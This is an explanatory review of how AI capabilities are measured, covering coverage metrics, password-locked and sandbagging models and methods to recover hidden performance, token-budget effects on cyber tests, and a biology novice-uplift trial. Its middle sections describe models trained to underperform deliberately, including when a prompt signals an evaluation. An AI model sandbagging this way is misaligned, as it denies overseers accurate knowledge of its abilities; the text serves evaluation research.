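Reinforcement learning looks better when a problem counts only if the model solves it in a larger share of attempts. On five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, the starting model solved 14.9% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts and 1.1% in at least four-fifths. After GRPO, the model solved 22.7% and 12.0%, respectively. The starting model was again Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so this result concerns further training of a chat model.

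Cover@τ does not settle which model has more ability, because the tester has to choose τ. A value of 0.8 suits someone who needs dependable work, but someone searching for a single proof may care about successes that occur once in a thousand attempts. Plotting Cover@τ across all values of τ avoids the choice, although estimating very low success rates takes many attempts.

Guessing cannot explain every base-model success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems each model solved, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had sound reasoning for five of six such problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model for four of six. A program that must pass every test is also hard to guess, as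 is a fully matching WebShop purchase, though Oh and colleagues found that the tasks contributing most to the tax were often ones the base model had solved only once in 128 attempts.

Reading solutions by hand is slow, so Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@k, which counts an answer only if it is correct and a second language model approves the reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether such judges notice errors. They made altered copies of each of 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish or Portuguese. In one copy they changed a number in the middle of the reasoning but left the final answer correct.

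Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of those with the changed number. They accepted solutions almost as often when the last quarter of the reasoning was missing, which is harder to excuse than a single wrong digit that a judge might reasonably forgive as a slip. The two larger judges accepted far fewer solutions when the final answer was wrong, but accepted more again if the reasoning had been altered to match it, so they were mostly checking whether the reasoning and the answer agreed.

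As a result, CoT-Pass@k now adds little information beyond ordinary coverage. The two differed by an average of 19.7 points for an older generation of models and 4.1 points for current ones. Neither figure reliably measures lucky guessing, because the judges miss so many errors.

Taşaltı and colleagues also found that raising the limit on a model's output could change pass@64 by more than fifty points. A model that runs out of tokens before stating its answer fails however many times it tries. The output limit may also have affected Cai and colleagues' results. One of their starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, is built for long reasoning, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems with one attempt and only 16.7% with 256. Such low scores suggest a problem with the setup, perhaps a short output limit. If the limit was too short, training could have raised coverage partly by teaching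 the model to finish within it.

### When coverage is useful

Yue and colleagues use coverage to study the limits of a model's ability, and say it is not meant to measure practical usefulness. A user who receives 64 answers, one of which is correct, still has to find the correct one. Majority voting helps only if the correct answer appears more often than any single wrong one.

Programs can check some kinds of work. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof, and good tests can reject most faulty code. With a perfect checker, the user's success rate equals coverage, and the base model in the invented example would be the better choice for anyone who can run 64 attempts.

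An imperfect checker reduces that advantage quickly. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and also 5% of wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. On a task that the base model solves 10% of the time, that answer is correct with probability

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%

If the model solves the task only 1% of the time, about 17% of the answers the checker accepts are correct. More attempts don't help, because the checker keeps accepting wrong answers at the same rate. The post-trained model would answer about six of the ten tasks correctly, so the base model would still be slightly ahead. If the checker accepted more than about 7.5% of wrong answers, the post-trained model would do better.

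On the four tasks the post-trained model never solves, the chance that the checker accepts at least one wrong answer in 64 attempts is 96%. Someone who relies on the checker would rarely learn that the model had failed.

Repeated attempts also have to be affordable and reversible. A simulated shop can be reset after a wrong purchase, but an agent that spends a customer's money cannot buy 128 products to find the right one. The post-trained gemma-4-31B would serve that customer better, since it got the purchase right on every attempt for 26% of the requests, while the base model did so for none. A person trying to break into a computer network may be able to retry easily and can usually tell when an attack has worked, so a success rate of one in a hundred may be enough.

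## Experiments on models trained to hide a known ability

Oh and colleagues could not tell whether the post-trained gemma-4-31B had really lost the WebShop solutions it no longer found, because nobody knew its maximal performance. Some researchers get around this problem by training a model to hide a known ability. They know how well the model performs when the ability is available, so they can measure how much of that performance an elicitation method recovers.

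Most of these experiments concern sandbagging, which is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes sandbagging that a developer induces, through instructions or training, from sandbagging that arises from a model's own learned objectives. Nearly all the experiments study the induced kind.

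The usual measure of success is the share of the hidden performance that a method recovers:

share recovered = (elicited score − hidden score) / (true score − hidden score)

The hidden score is the model's score while it is underperforming, and the true score is its score when the experimenters unlock it. Suppose a model answers 25% of questions correctly when locked and 85% when unlocked. If a tester who can't unlock it raises its score to 70%, the tester has recovered 45 of the 60 hidden percentage points, or 75%.

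The share of the gap recovered is unreliable when little was hidden. In one experiment, a model scored 90% when told to answer honestly and 86% when told to answer wrongly. On a test of 100 questions, recovering 100% of that gap means getting four more questions right. The share can also exceed 100%, by chance or because the method improved the model. The true score, like any maximal score, might rise with better tools.

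### Locking an ability behind a password

*Password-locked models*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposed testing capability evaluations on models that "aren't trying". Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) did this on a larger scale in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained each model to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. The default password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the problem. Most of the training prompts with weak answers contained a wrong password, so that the model would learn to give strong answers only with the right one.

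The locked models had about 7 billion weights. Their tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining mistakes in code and answering multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. Greenblatt and colleagues used separate problems for locking the models, eliciting the ability and scoring the result, so a model could not raise its score by memorizing answers.

Fine-tuning on good answers worked well, even without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model less to learn from. Training on one subject often unlocked others, including some locked with a different password.

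The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Greenblatt and colleagues used answers from Llama-7B, a weaker model, as demonstrations, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below their true scores, regardless of the number of examples. A tester with only mediocre demonstrations can therefore underestimate a model. This could happen in dangerous-capability testing, where expert demonstrations are scarce and a model may be better than the people who write them.

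Reinforcement learning is an alternative when a tester can recognize good answers but not write them. In one version, the model attempted 640 problems, the experimenters trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated this 50 times. This method recovered most of the hidden performance on code and code critiques. It did much worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated a very weak one, because the model almost never produced a correct solution to reward. Zhou's account of rare successes describes the same obstacle.

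### Changing a model's activity instead of its weights

A tester can also intervene while the model is running. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. In activation steering, the tester shifts these numbers in a chosen direction without changing the weights. Hofstätter and colleagues compared steering with prompting and fine-tuning in *The Elicitation Game* (2025). According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), Hofstätter and colleagues found that prompting and fine-tuning could bring out hidden abilities but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on code generation, and they recommended it to evaluators.

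Le and colleagues argue that steering failed because of how testers applied it. They recorded a locked model's activations on the same questions with and without the password, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction *v*. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount along such a direction. Their method, reference-grafting, sets the position along it to a fixed value:

h′ = h − (hᵀv)v + t\*v

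Here h is the activation, v has length 1, and hᵀv is the activation's current position along v. The formula replaces that position with t\*, the average position when the password is present. An automatic search chose five layers of the model for this replacement.

In the model they examined most closely, accuracy hardly changed until the position had moved about 60% of the way from its locked value to t\*, then rose steeply. A smaller push therefore has almost no effect. Setting the position to zero, another common form of steering, works only if zero lies past that threshold.

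Le and colleagues tested eleven locked models on multiple-choice science questions. The table gives the percentage of hidden performance recovered for six of them.

| Model | Hidden gap (points) | Reference-grafting | Fine-tuning | Setting to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80 | 98 | 102 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98 | 94 | 100 | 6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94 | 101 | 101 | 77 |
| Llama-3-8B | 82 | 96 | 92 | 68 |
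| Gemma-2-2B | 82 | 98 | 90 | 25 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 96 | 100 | 100 | 101 |

Across all eleven, grafting recovered 94% to 101% and fine-tuning 90% to 103%. Grafting along a random direction recovered almost nothing. Grafting also recovered 94% and 99% on two locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, but only 44% on a third.

The percentages don't compare fine-tuning and grafting on equal terms, because the two methods used different information. Fine-tuning used correct answers but not the password, whereas grafting used no correct answers but relied on unlocked activations that the experimenters recorded with the password. A tester examining a suspicious model has no password. When Le and colleagues estimated a direction without it, they recovered only about 28% of the gap on a test of hazardous knowledge, compared with about 90% when they used a handful of unlocked recordings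 taken on harmless science questions.

Grafting failed on models with a harder kind of lock called circuit-breaking, which also disrupts the model's internal activity when the password is missing. On models that Le and colleagues locked this way, grafting recovered −11% and fine-tuning at most 19%. The models' accuracy with the password stayed within 4 points of its original level, so they still had the ability.

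Grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap on a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues when the experimenters compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the share fell to 35% when only coherent answers counted. Scoring the letters alone would therefore have overstated how much usable ability the method restored.

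### When fine-tuning recovered little

Niyigaba and colleagues looked for signs of sandbagging in a model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They treated each head as a point in a network and linked heads whose activity varied together across 400 questions. When a prompt told the model to answer wrongly, heads had fewer links within their usual groups, for all four models and all four ways of forming the groups.

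They then switched off the heads that had lost the most links. On MMLU, this raised Mistral-24B's accuracy under the sandbagging prompt from about 24% to 53%, while switching off the same number of random heads gave 22%. Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from about 27% to 65%. Switching off the selected heads had little effect on the models' ordinary performance, lowering accuracy under the honest prompt by at most 1.25 points.

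They also tested models released by Hofstätter and colleagues. The next table gives accuracy, not the share recovered, so its numbers can't be compared with those for grafting.

| Method | Password-locked, from base model | Password-locked, from chat model | Circuit-broken, from base model | Circuit-broken, from chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the start of the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
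| Five worked examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Training only the selected heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

Fine-tuning did badly on the password-locked models, where simple prompts did well. One probable reason is that Niyigaba and colleagues used only four demonstrations in their main comparison of methods, while Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to recover most of the hidden performance on multiple-choice questions. Results from so little training also vary widely. For the locked model built from a base model, accuracy after fine-tuning had a standard deviation of 17 points across five runs.

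No method was best on all four models. Using five worked examples was the strongest method on the first model and nearly the weakest on the third. An evaluator who doesn't know how a model hides its ability would do better to try several methods than to rely on the one that did best in the last comparison.

### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Testers can use the password to confirm that a locked model has an ability, but fine-tuning could still have taught the ability again instead of revealing it. The problem is worse outside these experiments, where testers have no password to confirm that a model already had the ability before fine-tuning raised its score.

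Several results suggest that the demonstrations reveal a hidden ability rather than teach a new one. A large gain from a single demonstration can hardly be teaching, because one solved programming problem contains very little of what a model needs to solve hundreds of different ones. Locked models trained on Llama-7B's answers also outperformed Llama-7B, and they couldn't have copied that extra accuracy from the demonstrations. Grafting is even stronger evidence, because it writes the same few numbers into the model for every question, and those numbers contain no answers.

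The most direct control is to give the same training to a model that lacks the ability. Suppose fine-tuning raises a locked model's score from 25% to 80%, and raises the score of a comparable model that never had the ability from 25% to 35%. About 10 points of the locked model's 55-point gain then apparently came from new learning, and the other 45 from revealed ability. If the locked model's true score is 85%, this correction lowers the share of the hidden ability recovered from 92% to 75%.

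It is difficult to find a comparable model that lacks the ability. A smaller model would lack it but might also learn more slowly, so the tester would underestimate how much of the improvement came from teaching. Ideally, the control would have the same size and general training, but without the data that produced the ability. Researchers can build such pairs for small artificial tasks, but training a second frontier model for one test is rarely practical.

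A simpler control keeps the same model and changes the demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on the weak answers that the models already imitated. Accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks, though the examples contained nothing better to learn. Apparently, any kind of training can weaken a lock slightly, but the effect was much smaller than the gains from good demonstrations.

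In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that training on one correct demonstration restored the full performance of underperforming models but sometimes also raised the scores of models that hid nothing. Fine-tuning can therefore help estimate maximal performance, but a higher score afterward is weak evidence of concealment unless the tester knows how much an ordinary model would gain.

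### Planted and natural concealment

How experimenters hide a planted ability affects how easy it is to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained their models to do especially well at the hidden tasks. An ability that a model only picked up in pre-training might be further from its usual behavior and take more examples to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about intentional sandbagging.

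They also tested whether adding the lock late affected the results. Using very small models and an artificial task of applying functions to digits, they compared models that had learned the ability before the lock with models that had learned both together. The second group needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent. That is still a small number, but results from a toy task are weak evidence of how a large model would behave if concealment had developed throughout its training.

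Refusal training resembles a password lock in that fine-tuning on a small amount of data can undo it, as happened to models' safety training in several studies that Greenblatt and colleagues cite. But anyone who reads the output can see a refusal, whereas a locked model gives a wrong answer. The two may also differ internally. In Mistral-24B, instructions to answer wrongly reduced the links within groups of attention heads by 1.1 to 1.7 percentage points, while instructions to refuse reduced them by less than 0.2. These results come from prompting, so trained refusals could look different.

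The models that Le and colleagues locked also behave differently from models that are simply weak. A gap of 98 points means the locked model scores at most 2%, whereas guessing among four options would score about 25%. A model almost has to identify the right answer to avoid it so consistently. A locked model that imitates a weaker one would not show this pattern.

A model that underperformed to serve its own goals might do so case by case, with no single mechanism for a tester to find. The experiment closest to this case used no password and rewarded models for answering wrongly when the prompt indicated an evaluation. Grafting recovered 95% to 101% of the performance gap in models from three families. When the model wrote free text instead of choosing a letter, grafting failed in three of four training runs. The direction that Le and colleagues found for one way of inducing sandbagging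 also failed on others. A direction learned from prompted sandbagging recovered about 0% of the gap in models with fine-tuned locks. Success on planted locks may therefore not carry over to a model whose concealment arose in another way.

### Suppressed and absent knowledge

Knowledge is suppressed if a model has it but training or instructions keep the model from showing it, and absent if the model never learned it or has really lost it. Greenblatt and colleagues illustrate the difference with the example of translating French words. If the model translates well when a prompt asks it to imitate a professional translator, it already had the ability. If the prompt includes a French–English dictionary, the prompt supplied the knowledge the model lacked.

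A model that scores low without refusing may lack the necessary knowledge. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American government evaluation of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. K3 did much worse than the leading American models at offensive cybersecurity tasks, but it helped with them "without pushback", so refusals don't explain the result. The article suggests distillation as a possible cause, since a model trained on another model's outputs may not learn skills that rarely appear in those outputs.

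Moonshot then limited such skills on purpose in the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a post-trained version of K3 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without this removal solved 90.5%.

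Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, writes that Moonshot reduced the model's offensive capabilities. The scores are consistent with that description, but also with others. The cuts roughly doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about 83% of the uncut version's gain over K3 (47.7 of 57.2 points). General training in programming and debugging may have supplied most of the skill the test requires.

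The 9.5-point difference could reflect absent knowledge, such as techniques that appeared only in the removed material, or knowledge that is suppressed or poorly practiced. If Moonshot made the cuts only in the training it added to K3, whatever K3 already knew about attacks may still be in the weights, and the released model may use it less readily. Chance could also explain part of the difference, which would have a standard error of about 5 points on a test of 100 tasks and about 2.4 points on 400.

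More measurements could separate these explanations. A tester could give both versions many attempts at each task and see whether the gap in coverage closes. It should close if the released model still finds the same solutions but less often. The tester could also fine-tune both versions on the same few demonstrations of one type of flaw and score them on other types. Rapid improvement across all types would suggest suppressed knowledge, as in the password-locked models, where training on examples from one subject was enough to unlock the model. If the released model caught up only after long training on each technique, the knowledge was probably absent. Harder tasks would also help, because the uncut version already scores near the maximum.

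Outsiders can do only part of this. They can download the released weights from Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but the company did not release the uncut version, which serves as the unlocked model here. K3 is also available, but it would be a poor control because it lacks all of K3.1 Pro's later training, not just the material about attacks.

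## Dangerous-capability tests with varied budgets, tools and users

Most testers of dangerous capabilities have no unlocked version of a model for comparison, but they can keep the model fixed, put more effort into the test and see whether the score rises. If a model fails with a small budget and succeeds with a large one, the first result reflected the limits of the test as much as those of the model.

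### Early agents and better tools

METR ran an early study of this kind in March 2024, using agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. METR wanted to know how large a safety margin a developer should leave after testing a model, since further training by the developer, or by someone who stole the weights, might bring out abilities the test missed. The agents attempted 195 fairly easy tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, building a simple web service and finding answers online.

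METR began with the GPT-4 base model in a basic harness, with an example of agent behavior in the prompt. It then replaced the base model with two successive post-trained versions. Finally, it kept the newer version and improved the harness. It added OpenAI's format for tool calls, tools for browsing and editing files, and a second model that chose the best of eight proposed actions at each step.

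OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from about 5% to about 30%. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in the best harness brought a similar gain. METR's improvements added another 8 points, bringing the rate to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant. The 30% and 38% scores each had a margin of error of 6 points, so if the errors were independent, the true gain could be from zero to about 16 points.

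METR concluded tentatively that outsiders can't easily add much to a model that its developer has already trained well to act as an agent. But it had tried only some of the obvious methods, had not fine-tuned the model on human demonstrations, and had spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. Oh and colleagues later more than tripled base models' average coverage on one benchmark by giving them a suitable harness, so part of the gain that METR credited to OpenAI's training may have reflected weak elicitation of the base model. Two open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a tester can easily lower a score by choosing the wrong tools.

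The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before and after release, found a larger effect on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compared the strongest models in a minimal harness with the best agents from outside developers. In late 2024 the better harnesses increased the average success rate by almost 40%. New models in a minimal harness did not match the best agents of the previous generation. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI can't tell whether newer models need less help, the benchmark has become too easy, or harness developers haven't caught up yet.

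The same report acknowledges that AISI may underestimate what models can do because it often can't fine-tune them, gives them less computation than they could use, and doesn't always build a harness for the specific test.

### Fifty million tokens

METR's agents had stopped improving by the time they reached their limit of 500,000 tokens per task. For models of that period, a tester could set a moderate limit and assume a higher one would change little. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reported that this assumption had begun to fail for cybersecurity tasks with models released in November 2025.

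AISI and the security company Irregular each tested older and newer models on private sets of tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so AISI added a tool that condensed the earlier work and let the model continue.

Both older and newer models did better with a larger budget, but the newer ones gained more. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models' abilities.

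The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. Those budgets are 4.6 doublings apart, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 660 million tokens to reach 50%. If a danger threshold were set between 5% and 30%, the model would fall below it with the smaller budget and exceed it with the larger one.

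AISI and Irregular ran enough attempts to show that success rises with budget, but too few to estimate each success rate precisely. They also could not determine exactly how much of the gain came from the harness rather than the model. But newer models gained more than older ones in the same type of harness, so the harness alone can't explain the gain.

AISI's attempts cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per attempt. Repetition makes testing expensive, since ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $10,000 at AISI's average.

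To help evaluators choose a limit, Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the limit is very low, because almost no attempts succeed. It also rises when the limit is very high, because the tester keeps paying to run agents that have already made a fatal mistake. The cost per success is lowest somewhere in between, as in this invented example.

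| Token limit | Average cost per attempt | Successes in 100 attempts | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | $1 | 2 | $50 |
| 10 million | $4 | 20 | $20 |
| 50 million | $15 | 30 | $50 |

AISI suggests using the low point to avoid overspending. That suits someone buying a lot of work at a good price, but it can mislead in a danger test. In the example, raising the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens adds ten successes at $110 each. An attacker who wants to break into one valuable target may pay that, so the model's maximal performance includes those successes.

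### Capability as a curve

AISI's later and broader study, *More compute, more capability*, argued that testers should report a curve showing how success changes with the budget, rather than a single score. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the last score is only a lower bound.

The study extended the earlier work to software engineering, mathematics, academic questions and health. Raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro. On TerminalBench, scores kept rising at ten times the budget that public evaluations usually report.

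Readers can rarely place a model on such a curve from its published scores. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that the leaderboards for those two software benchmarks state no token limit. SWE-Bench Pro limits the number of turns instead. Its published limits convert to between about 473,000 and 16 million tokens, a more than thirtyfold difference.

An agent can use a large token budget on one long attempt or divide it among several short ones, as in a pass@k test. In a long attempt, the agent can build on its work and fix mistakes, while starting over can help it escape a bad start. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compared the two approaches using four agent systems on four benchmarks, with budgets of 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rated solutions on the Elo scale used for chess players, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

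On that scale, making independent attempts and keeping the best one gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget, because the odds are ten to one that the best of ten attempts beats one further attempt of the same kind. Long attempts kept improving across the whole range, but beyond a certain budget they gained less than 400 points from each further tenfold increase, and a tester would do better to start new attempts. That budget varied between systems and tasks, so a tester who wants the maximum has to try both long attempts and repeated ones.

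### Time horizons and the budget

Many forecasts of AI progress rely on a model's time horizon. To measure it, testers estimate how long each task would take a skilled person, then fit a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time. The horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance falls to a chosen level, usually 50% or 80%. An 80% horizon of two hours means the model has an 80% chance of completing a task that would take a person two hours. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

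The chosen level makes a large difference. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated that the leading models of the time had a horizon of about two hours at 50% success, but only about 40 minutes at 80%. A simple calculation in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) helps to explain the gap. If a task takes n independent steps and the model gets each one wrong with probability ε, its chance of completing the task is (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a small ε, the longest task it can complete with probability q therefore has about

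n ≈ −ln(q) / ε

steps. With an error rate of 1%, that is about 69 steps for a 50% chance and 22 steps for an 80% chance. The ratio is about three to one, close to the one in *BRIDGE*. The formula also shows why small improvements matter so much for long tasks, since halving the error rate doubles the horizon. An agent with tokens to spare can lower its error rate by checking its work.

A larger budget also gives the agent time to finish. For each of 78 cybersecurity tasks and 211 software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens and compared its token count with the time a person would need. Each doubling of the human time multiplied token use by about 1.6 to 2. Because the comparison used only the most economical runs, the extra tokens were not just waste. Longer tasks seem to need more computation, although individual tasks varied a great deal around the trend.

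A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, its simulated attack on a small company network. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, or about 1.5 million tokens for each hour of human work. At that rate, an agent with a limit of 2.5 million tokens would run out on any task that takes a person longer than about 100 minutes. It would still have enough tokens to attempt every shorter task in full, so its results would look like those of a model that can handle only short tasks.

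When AISI raised the limit on its narrower cybersecurity tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the leading models' 80% horizon rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. At 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work, 50 million tokens would cover about 33 hours. That rate is rough and comes from a different kind of task, but it suggests that something other than the token budget was limiting the models at the higher limit.

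The token budget also affects how fast progress appears. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that the horizon on its cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. A 60% increase in slope would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold.

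The trend becomes steeper because newer models gain more from additional tokens, so a low token limit reduces their performance more than that of older models. But newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, so a tester can't assume that a new model has every ability an older one showed.

### Where extra computation stops helping

On HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, every model in AISI's study stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra computation helps most when an agent can check its own work. An agent writing an exploit can run it, see whether it fails and try something else, but an agent giving medical advice usually gets no such feedback, so another million tokens of reasoning may not improve its advice.

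Feedback may not be the only factor, because results can differ within cybersecurity. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compared Cybench, a set of offensive tasks, with BOTS v1, a defensive benchmark. Larger budgets raised success on Cybench, where agents used them to explore for longer, run more commands and recover from mistakes. On BOTS v1, spending more did not meaningfully improve results, and the best-scoring model spent less than some others.

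To see the effect of a smaller budget, *Beyond Success Rate* checked which successes in completed runs had come before a lower limit. METR had done the same in 2024. This method avoids running everything again and removes random variation between runs from the comparison. But it assumes that the agent would have worked the same way under the lower limit. An agent that knew it had few tokens might have skipped some exploration and finished in time, so the method can exaggerate how much the larger budget helped.

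A plateau gives a tester a natural place to stop. METR (2026) notes that evaluators often report the score at which performance levels off as the budget grows, but that this score is undefined if performance never levels off. Evaluators can instead fix a target score and report the least money needed to reach it. This is often the more useful number for a danger test, since it can be compared with what an attacker could afford. But if a model never reaches the target, there is no finite cost to report, and the tester can't tell whether the next increase in budget would have been enough.

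A plateau can also come from an obstacle unrelated to ability. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists refusals, CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block bots) and infrastructure failures, and recommends that a person remove them when testing for a model's upper limit. A tester can do that for one or two large tasks but not for hundreds, and large tasks are expensive. The paper's own test, building an iPhone app, cost about $1,000, and an Anthropic experiment in which agents built a compiler cost about $20,000.

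### The GPT-6 cyber test

AISI's most recent cybersecurity test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, without human help. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 successes in 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra, at a median cost of $168, and 11 in 11 for GPT-6 Astra. From the 12 successes, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate under these conditions is above about 78%.

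The conditions favored the models. AISI switched off their cybersecurity safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The result therefore does not show that someone using the public version could break into a real company, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out.

AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling". This is right for the conditions it tested, because a better harness or a larger budget could only reveal more capability. The description does not extend to a network with active defenders, where the same models might succeed less often.

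A lower spending limit could have hidden many of GPT-6.2 Astra's successes. No AISI run in the March study cost more than $60, and a limit of that amount per run would have stopped at least half of Astra's runs before they succeeded. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt, but Thesis9 reports AISI's caution that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have changed that.

### Novices in a laboratory

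When a task requires physical work, the test result depends partly on the user. A model can explain a laboratory technique, but someone has to ask the right question, notice a wrong answer and carry out the work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a large randomized trial of how much models help people with almost no laboratory experience.

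Researchers recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, and gave each four hours of general training in using language models. They randomly assigned 77 to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone in four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of a kind used in gene therapy.

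| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the cell-growing task, among those who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant, and that comparison excludes people who dropped out or missed sessions, so the two groups may no longer be fully comparable. The main result shows no benefit but is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

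Hong and colleagues expected far more people to succeed, 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with models. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A later analysis of all five tasks combined estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). The group with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The evidence therefore favors a modest benefit over a very large one, for these people and these models.

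### What a null result for novices measures

Even a much larger trial with the same result would have measured only what these participants got out of the models in ordinary use, which is closer to typical performance. It would not have found the models' maximal performance, because a model might be able to give excellent advice that few novices know how to ask for.

Suppose 6% of people succeed without help and 30% succeed with the best advice a model can give, but only one user in ten is skilled enough to get that advice. The model would make those skilled users five times as likely to succeed, but the success rate for the whole group would rise only to 8.4%. Among 77 people, that is about two more successes than without the model, which a trial of this size could not distinguish from chance.

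Several of the trial's findings suggest that participants got less from the models than they could have. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph can help a model identify what has gone wrong with an experiment. No participant used more than 1.4 million tokens in eight weeks. That is less than 3% of what AISI allowed for a single attempt at a cybersecurity task, though the two studies may count tokens differently. Hong and colleagues suggest that effective use may take more prompting skill than participants had or could learn in four hours, and that novices may not know which answers to distrust.

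Other findings suggest that the models themselves were limited. For the DNA task, they often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People who used the models more did not clearly do better at growing cells, though the estimate was imprecise. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows hand movements that text describes poorly. More skilled users might have caught some of the errors, but they could not have drawn out knowledge that the models lacked.

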